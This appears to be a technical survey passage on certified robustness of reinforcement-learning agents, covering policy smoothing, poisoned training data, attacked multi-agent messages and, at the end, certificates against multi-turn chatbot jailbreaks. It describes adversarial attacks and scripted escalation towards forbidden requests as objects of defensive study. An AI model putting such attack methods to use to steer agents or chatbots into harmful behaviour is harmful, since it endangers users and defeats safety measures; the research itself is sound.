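An agent can earn a good score even if some of its actions change. In Pong, the paddle can drift while the ball flies away and still be back in time. Wu and colleagues found that their certified radii in Pong were low just after the ball started moving towards the opponent, when no move by the agent was critical. A radius is small when the network's reward estimates for the two best actions are close. Action certificates are therefore weakest at the steps where changing the action reduces the reward least. Yet a single step without a certificate leaves the whole episode without a guarantee, unless someone searches every episode that could follow from that step.

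*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward directly, without requiring the agent's actions to stay the same. In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation at every step and acts on the result. It runs its network once per step and takes no vote, so it decides as fast as an ordinary agent. Wu and colleagues' tree search relied on averaging over noisy copies, which took 2 to 9 seconds per action.

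The attacker has one budget for the whole episode. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the perturbations at each step, their combined length must satisfy

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

With B = 1, an attacker could change a single observation by 1, or each of 100 observations by 0.1. The attacker may choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the noise the agent added at earlier steps. The attacker does not know the noise for the current step, and the guarantee would not hold if the attacker could predict the agent's random numbers.

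### Why the classifier proof fails

Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem applies to a whole episode if the attacker fixes every perturbation before the episode starts, but not if the attacker adapts. In the fixed case, we can treat the episode as a single long input by stringing all its observations together and adding noise to every entry. The "class" is then the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent earned at least 15 points, and the theorem limits how far the attacker can lower the probability of a yes.

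Kumar and colleagues show why with a two-step episode. In a simple version, each true observation is 0 and the noise has standard deviation σ. Without an attack, the pairs of noisy observations from many episodes form a round cloud centred on (0, 0). An attacker who always adds b to the second observation moves the whole cloud up by b, just as an attack on an image moves its cloud of noisy copies.

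An adaptive attacker can watch the agent's first action, which may reveal whether the first noisy observation was above or below 0. The attacker then adds b to the second observation if the first was above 0 and subtracts b if it was below. The right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down, so the result is no longer Gaussian. The classifier proof compares two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, so it doesn't apply here.

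### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

For a classifier, the worst case is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to the perturbation. An adaptive attack has no single direction, so its worst case could be far more complicated. Kumar and colleagues prove that it is no more harmful than the half-space. They call the central result an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

The proof applies to any yes-or-no question about an episode. Let p be the probability that the answer is yes when nobody attacks. The offset at each step is the noise plus the perturbation.

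1. Replace a random attacker with a deterministic one. If an attacker tosses a coin between a perturbation that leaves a 70% chance of a yes and one that leaves 80%, the average is 75%. Always choosing the first does more harm. The same reasoning applies at every step, so some attacker who never randomizes does at least as much harm as any who does. This attacker can still react to what happens.
2. Compare the probability of each possible episode with and without the attack. The environment and the policy respond to the offset in the same way whether it came from noise or from the attacker. Their probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves only the Gaussian noise, so the proof needs no knowledge of the game or the network.
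3. Let the attacker spend whatever budget remains at the last step. This cannot reduce the harm in the worst case. Once the history is fixed, the last perturbation is an ordinary shift of a Gaussian cloud, and the harm depends on its length but not on its direction. One can therefore turn it so that it changes only the first number in the observation.
4. Move that spending back one step. With the earlier history fixed, the last two perturbations together shift one larger Gaussian cloud. If the attacker had 5 left and spent 3 on the first of these steps, 4 remains for the second, because 3² + 4² = 5². The combined shift has length 5 however the attacker divides it. Spending all 5 on the first of the two steps therefore gives the same worst-case probability.
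5. Repeat this until the whole budget B falls on the first number of the first observation. The worst case is then a question whose answer is yes when the noise in that one number is below a threshold. Without an attack this has probability p, so the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p). The attack moves the noisy number B closer to it.

The probability of a yes under any attack with budget B is therefore at least

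Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the formula for the share of votes a smoothed classifier keeps, with B in place of the perturbation size. Suppose the agent earns at least 15 points in 95% of its noisy episodes, and B = σ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, an attacked agent still earns at least 15 points with probability Φ(0.645), or 74%.

| Probability without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
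| 80% | 63% | 44% | 12% | 2% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The two-step example also shows why adapting does not help the attacker here. The region that loses the most probability under the split attack has two pieces: the points on the right where the second noisy observation is below some number c, and the points on the left where it is above −c. Without an attack, each piece contains a fraction Φ(c/σ) of its half of the cloud. The attack moves each half towards its boundary by b, which reduces both fractions to Φ((c − b)/σ). A half-space attacked by a fixed shift of length b gives the same two fractions.

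Adaptation can still help an attacker against a real agent. In Pong, an attacker who waits until the ball nears the paddle should do much more damage than one who picks the moment in advance. The bound already covers the case of a game and a policy for which the simplest attack does as much damage as any attack can.

### From probabilities to an average score

The theorem bounds the probability of passing one threshold, but people usually want to know the average total reward. If the total reward is a non-negative whole number, its average is the sum of the probabilities of earning at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on. Each of these is the probability of passing one threshold, so the theorem applies to each.

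Suppose an agent can earn 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and that without an attack it earns at least 1 point with probability 99%, at least 2 with 95% and all 3 with 80%. Its average reward is 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 = 2.74. According to the table, an attack with B = σ can lower these probabilities to no less than about 0.91, 0.74 and 0.44, so the average under attack is at least 2.09. For rewards on a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral, and if rewards can be negative, one subtracts a second integral.

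In practice one has to estimate the probabilities, by letting the noisy agent play many episodes with no attacker. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error at every threshold at once. With m episodes and a failure probability α, none of the estimates is off by more than

√(ln(2/α) / (2m)).

For 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, this is 0.014. Lowering the three probabilities in the example by that much before applying the theorem reduces the guaranteed average from 2.09 to 1.96. The 95% confidence applies to the whole result, regardless of episode length.

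The estimate uses rewards that the agent collected, so it does not depend on the accuracy of a Q-network. Unlike the tree search, it accounts for randomness in the environment. The theorem does not refer to the action, so it also covers steering angles and other continuous actions, for which Zhang and colleagues had left the reward bound open a year earlier. But the guarantee applies to an average over many episodes, so an attacker may still ruin a particular one.

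### A game that attains the bound

No better bound is possible from p, B and σ alone. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which action 1 earns the full reward and action 2 earns nothing. The agent takes action 1 if the first number in its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and action 2 otherwise. Without an attack, it earns the reward with probability p. An attacker who raises the first number by B cuts this probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), which is exactly the bound.

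The bound on the average is also tight if the probabilities are known exactly. An attack can reach it when the reward falls in steps as the first noisy number rises, with the steps placed to match the agent's known distribution of rewards, because the same attack then lowers the probability at every threshold to its bound.

In these games, a single disturbance at the start decides the outcome, and the agent cannot recover. Few real games are like this, but the certificate has to allow for such a game because it uses no information about the real one.

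### Four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence for each bound.

- **Cartpole** is the pole-balancing exercise, with at most 200 steps.
- **Pong**, in a shortened version, ends after the first goal, typically after about 100 steps. The agent earns 1 for scoring and 0 for conceding.
- **Freeway** is the road-crossing game at its hard setting, stopped after 250 steps.
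- **Mountain Car** requires the agent to drive a car to a destination within 999 steps. The action is an acceleration, which can take any value in a range, and the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise.

In Pong and Mountain Car, the average reward is the probability of success, so one threshold is enough. In Cartpole, the agent earns the point for step 50 only if the pole is still up at step 50, so each of the 200 points depends on a yes-or-no outcome. Kumar and colleagues separately estimated the probability that the pole is still up at each step, using the count-based bound that Cohen and colleagues use for votes. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they allowed each estimate a 0.025% chance of failure. The resulting guarantees were slightly better than those from the inequality above.

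The Atari games included some randomness in how the agent's actions took effect. In a fully predictable game, an agent could be perfectly robust by memorizing a winning sequence of moves and ignoring its observations, which would make the test pointless.

These agents choose each action from several recent frames, four in the Atari games and five in Cartpole. The attacker may alter each frame once, when it arrives, and the altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. This assumption fits an attacker who can interfere with a camera but cannot change the frames the agent has stored.

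For comparison, Kumar and colleagues attacked ordinary agents with a method that saves its budget by altering an observation only if this can make the agent choose an action whose estimated value is well below that of the best one. In Pong and Cartpole, the attacked agents scored less on average than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to score under any attack with the same budget. Kumar and colleagues report no such result for Freeway or Mountain Car.

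The Cartpole comparison depends partly on how fragile the undefended agent is. The five-frame version was much easier to attack than the single-frame version, perhaps because its network has 20 inputs instead of four. With a single frame, the smoothed agent still outperformed the undefended one at large attack budgets.

They also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging over 128 draws of noise to find a perturbation. The agents did far better than guaranteed. Either the bounds are loose for these games or the attack was weak, and the experiment doesn't show which. In one respect, a smoothed agent is harder to attack than a smoothed classifier. An attacker only has to change the classifier's majority answer, but the agent acts on a single noisy observation, so a perturbation that would usually change its action may fail on that draw.

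Certification took a moderate amount of computing. One noisy episode of shortened Pong lasted under half a second, so 10,000 of them take a little over an hour. Wu and colleagues' tree searches took from a few hours to five days.

The larger drawback is worse performance, because the agent has to act on noisy observations even when nobody attacks. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent's certified average reward is well below what it could earn without noise, and falls rapidly to zero as the attack budget grows.

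### The full game of Pong

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 goals. The certificates were no longer better than an undefended agent's score under attack, although the rules and images were the same as in the shortened game.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to the worst case that the theorem allows for, in which one disturbance lowers all future rewards. In Pong, however, only the positions of the paddles and the momentum of the ball carry over from one round to the next, so an attack on one round makes the agent lose about one goal.

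Suppose an attack of length b is enough to make an undefended agent lose one round. To do the same in 21 rounds, the attacker has to repeat it 21 times, which takes a budget of

√(21·b²) ≈ 4.6b.

The budget needed to do serious harm grows with the square root of the number of rounds. To keep the guarantee useful at 4.6b, σ would have to grow by the same factor. But the agent still has to find the ball in each frame, and a longer game does not help it do that under more noise.

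If σ equals b, a smoothed agent that wins a single round with probability 95% is guaranteed at least a 74% chance of winning against an attack of length b. Against an attack of length 4.6b, that guarantee falls to 0.2%, and even an agent that wins with probability 99.9% is guaranteed only about 7%. An undefended agent attacked with a budget somewhat below 4.6b would still win some rounds, so its measured score is higher than the smoothed agent's guarantee.

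Smoothed agents may still play full Pong well under attack, despite this failure. If the rounds were completely separate, an attacker who spread B = σ evenly over 21 of them would have only 0.22σ for each. By the same formula, this could lower the chance of winning a round from 95% to 92% at worst. A proof along these lines would have to use the fact that the rounds are nearly separate, which policy smoothing leaves out so that it applies to any game.

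### Wu and colleagues' bounds for a whole episode

Wu and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time. Besides the tree search, they proved two bounds for an agent that adds one draw of noise to each observation, as in policy smoothing. Their attacker may alter each of H observations by up to ε, so the combined length of the attack is at most √(H·ε²) = ε√H.

The expectation bound treats the average total reward as a function of all the perturbations together and limits how fast it can change. If the total reward lies between J_min and J_max, the average under attack is at least

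average without an attack − 0.80 · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ.

For the agent with up to 3 points and an average of 2.74, the bound under an attack with ε√H = σ is 2.74 − 2.39 = 0.35. The threshold calculation gave 2.09 for an attack of the same length. Once ε√H exceeds 1.25σ, the subtracted amount is larger than the whole range of possible rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use.

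Their percentile bound is much better. The p-th percentile of the total reward is the level that a share p of episodes do not exceed, so p = 0.5 gives the median. Under attack, the p-th percentile is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For the median, with ε = 0.01, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, ε√H is 0.1 and p′ is Φ(−1), about 0.16. If the noisy agent earns more than 18 points in 84% of its episodes when nobody attacks, its median score under attack is at least 18.

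Wu and colleagues used 500-step episodes in their Atari experiments. With the same ε and σ, p′ falls to 0.013, so the guarantee for the median depends on the worst 1.3% of unattacked episodes. The number of sampled episodes also limits certification. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, no guarantee is possible once p′ is below about 0.0003, because the sample may contain no episode that bad. For the median over 500 steps, p′ falls below that level when ε exceeds about 0.15σ.

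### Whether the percentile bound covers an adaptive attacker

The proofs of both bounds treat the perturbations as a fixed list, chosen before the agent draws any noise. Wu and colleagues state in an appendix that the method "cannot be applied against an adaptive attacker". They add that this restriction does not affect their action certificates or the tree search. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction between the two groups' smoothing results in *ReCePS*, which develops a different way to bound the average reward.

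An attacker who has to choose every perturbation in advance is a weak opponent. In Pong, such an attacker would have to decide how to alter frame 300 without knowing where the ball will be.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem closes this gap. Both papers use the same agent, and an attacker who changes each of H observations by at most ε never exceeds a total budget of ε√H, even if the changes depend on earlier steps. Setting B = ε√H in the theorem therefore proves the percentile bound for adaptive attackers too.

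### A budget per step or per episode

The per-step and total limits on the attacker are related like the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls around an image. A guarantee for a total budget B also covers an attacker who changes each of the H steps by up to B/√H. A guarantee for changes of up to ε per step covers a total budget of only ε, because an attacker with a larger total budget could use it all on one step.

Which limit is realistic depends on the attacker. A total budget fits an attacker who risks detection with every change and so has to choose a few good moments. An attacker who has taken control of a camera can alter every frame, so a limit per step is more realistic.

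When the attacker's limit applies to each step, the smoothing guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer, even if σ and ε stay the same. Suppose the agent reaches its target in 95% of noisy episodes and the attacker can change each observation by up to 0.1σ. The attacker's total budget is σ after 100 steps, 2σ after 400 and 3σ after 900 (90 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second). The guaranteed probability of reaching the target is then 74%, 36% and 9%, respectively.

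## 2022 to 2026: broader guarantees for sequences of decisions

Policy smoothing guarantees an agent's average reward when an attacker alters its observations within a total Euclidean budget. Later work extended guarantees to attacks on things other than observations, other ways of measuring the attacker's changes, and summaries of the reward other than the average. Researchers also began to train agents specifically for larger certificates. However, the tests stayed small, using pole balancing, a simulated moon lander, simulated walking robots, a simplified motorway and Atari games.

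### Poisoned training data and teams of agents

An attacker can also tamper with an agent's training data. *COPA* (2022) certifies agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. It splits the episodes into separate groups, trains one policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 policies vote 35 to 15, nine such changes can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the chosen action the same. To bound the total reward, *COPA* searches a tree of possible episodes, much as Wu and colleagues did for altered observations. The guarantee assumes that the agent's observations are correct once it is in use.

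An attacker has more places to interfere when there are several agents. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) smooths every agent's observations, keeps the agents' policies fixed, and uses a tree search to bound the team's reward. Each agent's certificate has some chance of being false, so the method has to control the errors across the whole team.

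*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) instead lets the attacker rewrite fewer than half of the messages an agent receives. The agent makes a decision from each of many small random subsets of the messages, then combines the results. If four of nine messages are false and each subset holds one message, five of the nine possible subsets contain no false message. The final action is then one that the agent would also have chosen from some subset without false messages. This guarantee assumes that the agent's own observations are correct.

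### Every reward distribution near the original

In 2023, Mu and colleagues returned to average reward under altered observations. They looked for the lowest average reward among all probability distributions close to the one the agent produces when nobody attacks. Policy smoothing instead bounds the probability of passing each reward threshold and adds up the results.

Let p be the distribution of the noisy agent's episodes without an attack and q the distribution under attack. An f-divergence measures how far apart they are:

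D(q, p) = average over episodes from p of f(q/p),

where q/p is the ratio of an episode's two probabilities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If every permitted attack keeps D at or below some number d, the lowest average reward over all distributions with D ≤ d is a valid bound. The search may include distributions that no attack can produce, which makes the bound lower than necessary but still sound.

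One cannot search over all distributions directly, so Mu and colleagues solve the dual problem. For a total reward J, it is to find the numbers ν > 0 and η that maximize

ν · [η − average over episodes from p of f*(η + d − J/ν)],

where f*(y) is the highest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. The unknown distribution q has disappeared, and the average needs only episodes without an attack. Any admissible ν and η give a valid bound, so the method chooses them from 1,000 episodes and then computes the bound from 10,000 fresh ones, with 99% confidence.

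For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Euclidean budget B, the hockey-stick divergence limits how far an attack can raise the probability of any outcome above a chosen multiple λ of its original value. When B = σ and λ = 2.4, the excess is at most about 0.15.

The agent from the earlier example earns 0, 1, 2 or 3 points with probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15% and 80%. For this agent, the worst distribution puts as much probability as possible on low scores.

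1. The probability of 0 points rises to 2.4 × 1% + 15%, or about 17%.
2. The probabilities of 1 and 2 points rise to 2.4 times their old values, about 10% and 36%.
3. The remaining 37% stays on 3 points.

The average is 1.92, and no other λ does noticeably better. Policy smoothing guaranteed 2.09 for the same agent and attack.

This result conflicts with the claim by Mu and colleagues that their bound is always at least as high. One step of their proof assumes that the probabilities of passing the thresholds add up to 1, but in the example they add up to 2.74. A more general reason to doubt the claim is that Kumar and colleagues had shown that some game attains the policy smoothing bound exactly, so no sound method can prove a higher bound from the same rewards and noise.

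In the published plots, the new bound is nevertheless higher for pole balancing and especially for Freeway at large budgets. If both calculations are correct, the difference must come from how the methods allow for a limited sample. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, policy smoothing subtracts 0.016 from every estimated probability. This weakens the guarantee most when the agent almost always succeeds. An estimate of 99.9% becomes 98.3%, which lowers the guarantee against an attack with B = σ from 98% to 87%. The plotted advantage shrinks as σ grows, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the larger spread of rewards under heavy noise.

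### Budgets in other norms

The divergence approach can handle other budgets if one can work out d for them. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes in an episode, Mu and colleagues use total variation distance, the most by which an attack can change the probability of any event. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove that this distance is at most

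2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1.

For B = σ it is 0.38, so in the worst case 38% of the probability moves from the best episodes to the worst, lowering the example's average from 2.74 to 1.59.

The older bound of 2.09 also applies to this attacker. The Euclidean length of a perturbation never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of σ also stays within a Euclidean budget of σ. With Gaussian noise, the ℓ1 certificate therefore gives a weaker guarantee than policy smoothing.

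Both groups calculate the divergence as if the attacker altered only the first observation. On its own, that calculation would not cover an attacker who waits for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it limits how much an adaptive attacker can change the probability of any yes-or-no event in an episode. Total variation and hockey-stick divergence are both defined in terms of such changes.

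Mu and colleagues extend the guarantees to attacks on actions, where the attacker's budget is an ℓ0 count, the number of steps at which it may replace the agent's chosen action. Adding noise to the observations doesn't help, because the attacker acts after the agent has decided. They therefore make the agent depart from its preferred action at random with a fixed probability, both in training and in use.

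The proof requires this randomness. If an agent always pushed the cart left in some state, an attacker who forced it right would create episodes that never occur otherwise, and unattacked episodes would provide no information about their reward, however many were collected. If the agent sometimes pushes right without being forced, such episodes have a known probability, and the divergence stays finite. In pole balancing, more frequent random actions gave better guarantees against many replaced actions, but the randomness also means that the agent makes deliberate mistakes when nobody attacks.

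### A policy with a built-in limit

A policy can be certified without sampling thousands of episodes if small changes to its input cannot greatly change its network's output. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024; first posted in December 2023) introduced such a policy, SortRL, for ℓ∞ changes. Its network has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, no action's score changes by more than ε.

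Each unit in the network works in four steps.

1. It adds a trainable number to each of its inputs.
2. It takes absolute values.
3. It sorts the results from largest to smallest.
4. It multiplies them by fixed weights that shrink by a constant factor and add up to at most 1, and sums them.

The layer sorts the absolute values of its inputs from largest to smallest, then takes a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the inputs 0.2, −0.8 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525. None of these steps can increase the largest change among the inputs, so stacking layers keeps the Lipschitz constant at most 1, as in Parseval networks.

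The margin can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so the action cannot change within a radius of half the margin. Certifying the action against a change of one brightness level, 1/255, requires a margin of 2/255.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not train this network well. Absolute values push every layer's outputs upwards, and subtracting the mean output is difficult because the agent's observations shift as its behaviour changes. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and record 100,000 frames of its play, with the action it chose in each. They then train the new network to score those actions well above the alternatives.

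The table gives the share of actions certified at 1/255 and the scores under a gradient attack at 5/255. The relaxation-trained agents are from Zhang and colleagues, with results as reported by Nie and colleagues.

| Game | Certified: relaxation-trained | Certified: RadialRL | Certified: SortRL | Attacked score: RadialRL | Attacked score: SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 100% | 99.82% | 99.94% | 29.1 | 33.9 |
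| RoadRunner | 60.20% | 99.42% | 99.98% | 23,820 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 100% | 89.49% | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 97.63% | 98.17% | 99.69% | 1,183 | 1,318 |

Earlier methods had already certified almost every action in most of these games, so the improvement at one brightness level is small. The scores at five levels improve much more, but they were measured under attacks and are not guarantees. Without an attack, the SortRL agents matched ordinary ones on these four games and did slightly worse on two simple control tasks.

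Rates this close to 100% could reduce the computation needed to bound total reward. In BankHeist, about three of every 1,000 steps would lack a certificate. The game has 18 actions, so if every path contained exactly three such steps, a tree search would follow at most 18³ = 5,832 episodes.

### Training for a larger certified radius

Agents meant for policy smoothing were previously trained on noisy observations, but their training objective did not include the certificate. CAMP, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, adds an objective for it. This is difficult because there is no formula for the radius at a target reward. Finding it requires trying different attack budgets until the guaranteed average reward falls to the target, and gradient descent cannot work through that search.

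Wang and colleagues therefore train on a simpler radius that does have a formula. If the total reward lies between a and b, the noisy agent averages m, and the target is t, it is

σ · [Φ⁻¹((m − a)/(b − a)) − Φ⁻¹((t − a)/(b − a))].

For pole balancing with rewards from 0 to 200, σ = 0.4 and a target of 140, an average reward of 180 gives a certified radius of 0.30, and an average of 190 gives 0.45.

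They then argue that an agent keeps its average high under attack if few of its actions change, and that an action is harder to change when its estimated value has a large lead over the runner-up's. They therefore add a penalty at every step where the lead is below a chosen size. They set that size to the range of the network's values in the current batch, which makes sense because a certified radius depends on the lead relative to the range.

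The penalty interferes with learning because a Q-network's outputs are supposed to predict reward, and forcing them apart makes those predictions inaccurate. CAMP therefore uses two networks. A reference network learns to predict reward in the usual way from noisy observations. A second network, the one that will play, copies the reference network's choice of action but can score that action further above the others.

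These approximations cannot make the final certificate false, because Wang and colleagues certify the trained agent with ordinary policy smoothing on 10,000 games. The largest gain came in pole balancing with five frames of memory. At σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed average for budgets between 0.2 and 1, compared with training on noise alone. It also did much better on a simulated motorway. The gains were smaller on three Atari games. Pong again ended after one round, so the results do not show whether CAMP overcomes policy smoothing's failure on the full game.

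The extra objective reduced reward only slightly when nobody attacked. In the worst of four tests, the five-frame pole-balancing agent averaged 195.8 points instead of 199.5, and there was no loss in the other three. These agents had trained without noise, though, so the figures don't include the reward an agent loses by acting on noisy observations. Training took about twice as long in five of six tasks.

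Some of the CAMP agents' decisions were still almost ties. For each pole-balancing agent, Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest lead between actions in 10,000 games. It was zero for ordinary agents and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP agents. The guaranteed reward could still rise because policy smoothing does not require every action to stay the same.

### Removing weights lowers the bound, not always the risk

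Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, link it to the limit that Zhang and colleagues had proved on the reward an attacker can take away. That limit is proportional to D, the most that a permitted perturbation can change the policy's action probabilities. For a policy that chooses at random from a smooth distribution over actions, they show that D is at most

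c · L · ε.

Here ε is the size of the perturbation, c is a constant (1/4 for a policy that picks from a list of actions), and L is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is at most the Frobenius norm of the layer's weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Pruning sets weights to zero, which cannot increase this norm or the alternative norm the paper allows, so it cannot raise the bound.

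The theorem does not fully support the title, because a lower upper bound on the damage does not guarantee less damage. For example, a policy network could have one input x and two units that both compute ReLU(x), with the first unit minus the second as its output. The output is always zero, so no attack can affect it. The two layers each have norm √2, so L is 2. Pruning the weight on the second unit lowers L to 1.41 but makes the policy less robust, because the output becomes ReLU(x), which an attacker can change.

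The bound is also too high to be useful in ordinary cases. With three layers, each of norm 2, L is 8. For c = 1/4, ε = 0.05 and the earlier factor of 19,800 in front of D, the bound on the loss is about 1,980, but the agent can lose at most 100. If pruning cut each norm to 1.8, the bound would fall to about 1,440, which is still far above 100.

The experiments are better evidence that pruning can help. Pedley and colleagues pruned agents gradually during training on three simulated robots and tested them against four kinds of attack. At the best level of pruning for each robot, scores under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of unpruned agents. A one-legged hopper became more robust until about 40% of its weights were removed, and a simulated cheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70%. A two-legged walker's performance collapsed beyond 50%. The theorem does not cover these agents'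 training as a whole, because weights can grow again between rounds of pruning.

Gains also depended on the attack. They were largest against attacks designed to change the agent's behaviour in general, and smaller and less consistent against one that searches for the observation with the lowest estimated value.

### Guarantees for a cautious user

An average can hide rare disasters. An agent that always earns 10 points and one that earns 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin have the same average, but someone running a power plant would prefer the first. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published certificates for such preferences. They replace the average reward with the exponential utility

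(1/β) · ln(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the total reward and a negative β expresses aversion to risk. For small β this is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.1, the steady agent is still worth 10, but the coin-tossing one is worth only 5.7.

The certificate uses the same dual problem as before, with the reward replaced by its exponential. For the agent with up to 3 points and β = −1, the utility without an attack is 2.47. Under an attack with B = σ, the hockey-stick calculation guarantees a utility of about 1.37.

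Policy smoothing could have provided this guarantee too. It already gives a lower bound on the probability that the reward passes each threshold, and together these bounds give a lower bound on any summary that rises with the reward. In the example, it guarantees 1.53.

More usefully, Li and colleagues found that risk-averse training usually gave better guarantees than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain average. They trained agents with different values of β and certified them all in the same way. In the moon lander task, the guaranteed average rose as β decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. It also rose and then fell in pole balancing and a machine-maintenance problem.

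They explain it with the maintenance problem. A machine wears out over time, and the agent decides at each step whether to repair it for a cost of 2 or risk a breakdown that costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse agent sets the threshold lower, so an attacker who makes the machine look healthier than it is has less chance of causing a breakdown. With too much caution, the agent pays for repairs it doesn't need. (The wear formula as printed never lets the machine reach the broken state, which must be a misprint, since repairs would otherwise be pointless.)

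The advantage of risk-averse training was largest for large attacks, and the bound may explain why. In the lander task, σ was 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20σ. At a budget of 4σ, total variation is already 0.95, so an ℓ1 bound lets an attacker move 95% of the probability to the worst episodes. Over most of the tested range, the guarantee is therefore little more than the reward of the agent's worst episodes, which risk-averse training is meant to improve. A sound guarantee of this kind has to use the lowest reward the task allows, since the lowest reward in a sample may be too high if a worse episode has not occurred.

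### Certifying a conversation

A chatbot also makes decisions in sequence, and people can steer it towards a harmful answer over several messages. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026), Liu, Chong and colleagues tried to apply the theory of attacked agents to this case. Their certificate has three ingredients.

- **The state** is an embedding of the conversation so far, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from the text.
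- **The perturbation** is a change of up to five characters in each user message, starting from a fixed reference message.
- **The guaranteed property** is that all of the first k replies are safe, as judged by a program that looks for refusals and for a list of dangerous keywords.

The simplest way to get a guarantee for a whole conversation is to multiply the guarantees for each turn. Suppose the next reply is safe with probability at least p, for every safe conversation so far and every permitted message. Then the probability that k replies in a row are safe is at least pᵏ, even if the attacker adapts. This bound falls quickly. With p = 0.95, it is about 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty.

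Liu and colleagues propose two assumptions to slow the decline. The first groups conversations into a few clusters, called modes, and gives each mode its own safety rate, with separate rates for moving between modes. The second, safety persistence, requires that from any safe conversation, whatever the attacker does, the next state has a probability of at least β of both being safe and keeping a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The probability of k safe replies is then at least βᵏ, which they present as an improvement whenever β is larger than p.

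But β cannot be larger than the true worst-case p, because persistence requires a safe reply plus a further condition, and so is never more likely than a safe reply alone. For the chatbot LLaMA-2, Liu and colleagues report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78. Only estimation error can make β the larger of the two.

Their main formula, which combines modes and persistence, has a similar problem. It equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for every move between modes, so it can never exceed that bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, they report 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone, so these figures do not follow from the theorem.

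| Model | Turns | Reported bound | pᵏ | Conversations that stayed safe in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 44% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 20% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 18% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 | 5 | 36% | 29% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 | 20 | 2% | 1% | 22% |

Even the plain product pᵏ depends on a value of p that nobody has established. The rates in each mode come from 100 randomly edited messages, so they measure the average case, not the worst case. If 97 of the 100 edits lead to a refusal, an attacker can use one of the other three. The smoothing theorems for classifiers turn an average under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for a system that adds the noise itself and votes over the results. They don't cover the tested chatbots, which answer each message as they receive it.

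Even if all 100 replies were safe, a sample this small would give a lower bound of only 0.97 on the safety rate at 95% confidence, which allows a guarantee of at most 55% over 20 turns.

Persistence is even harder to check because it has to hold for every safe conversation, including kinds that don't appear in the 500 ordinary dialogues used to find the modes. It is also defined using a distance from the unsafe region, but the safety program only returns "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues give conditions for proving persistence from limits on how fast the state can change, but acknowledge that these conditions give β = 0 in many practical settings. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate persistence from samples.

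The last column of the table comes from scripted conversations that begin harmlessly and move step by step towards a forbidden request. In every test, more conversations stayed safe than the bound required. This only weakly supports the bound, because a fixed script with random typing errors is a much weaker test than an attacker who searches for a message that works. Liu and colleagues say that their formal guarantee does not cover such escalation. It applies to an attacker who can misspell a given question, but people who talk chatbots into harmful answers choose the questions themselves.
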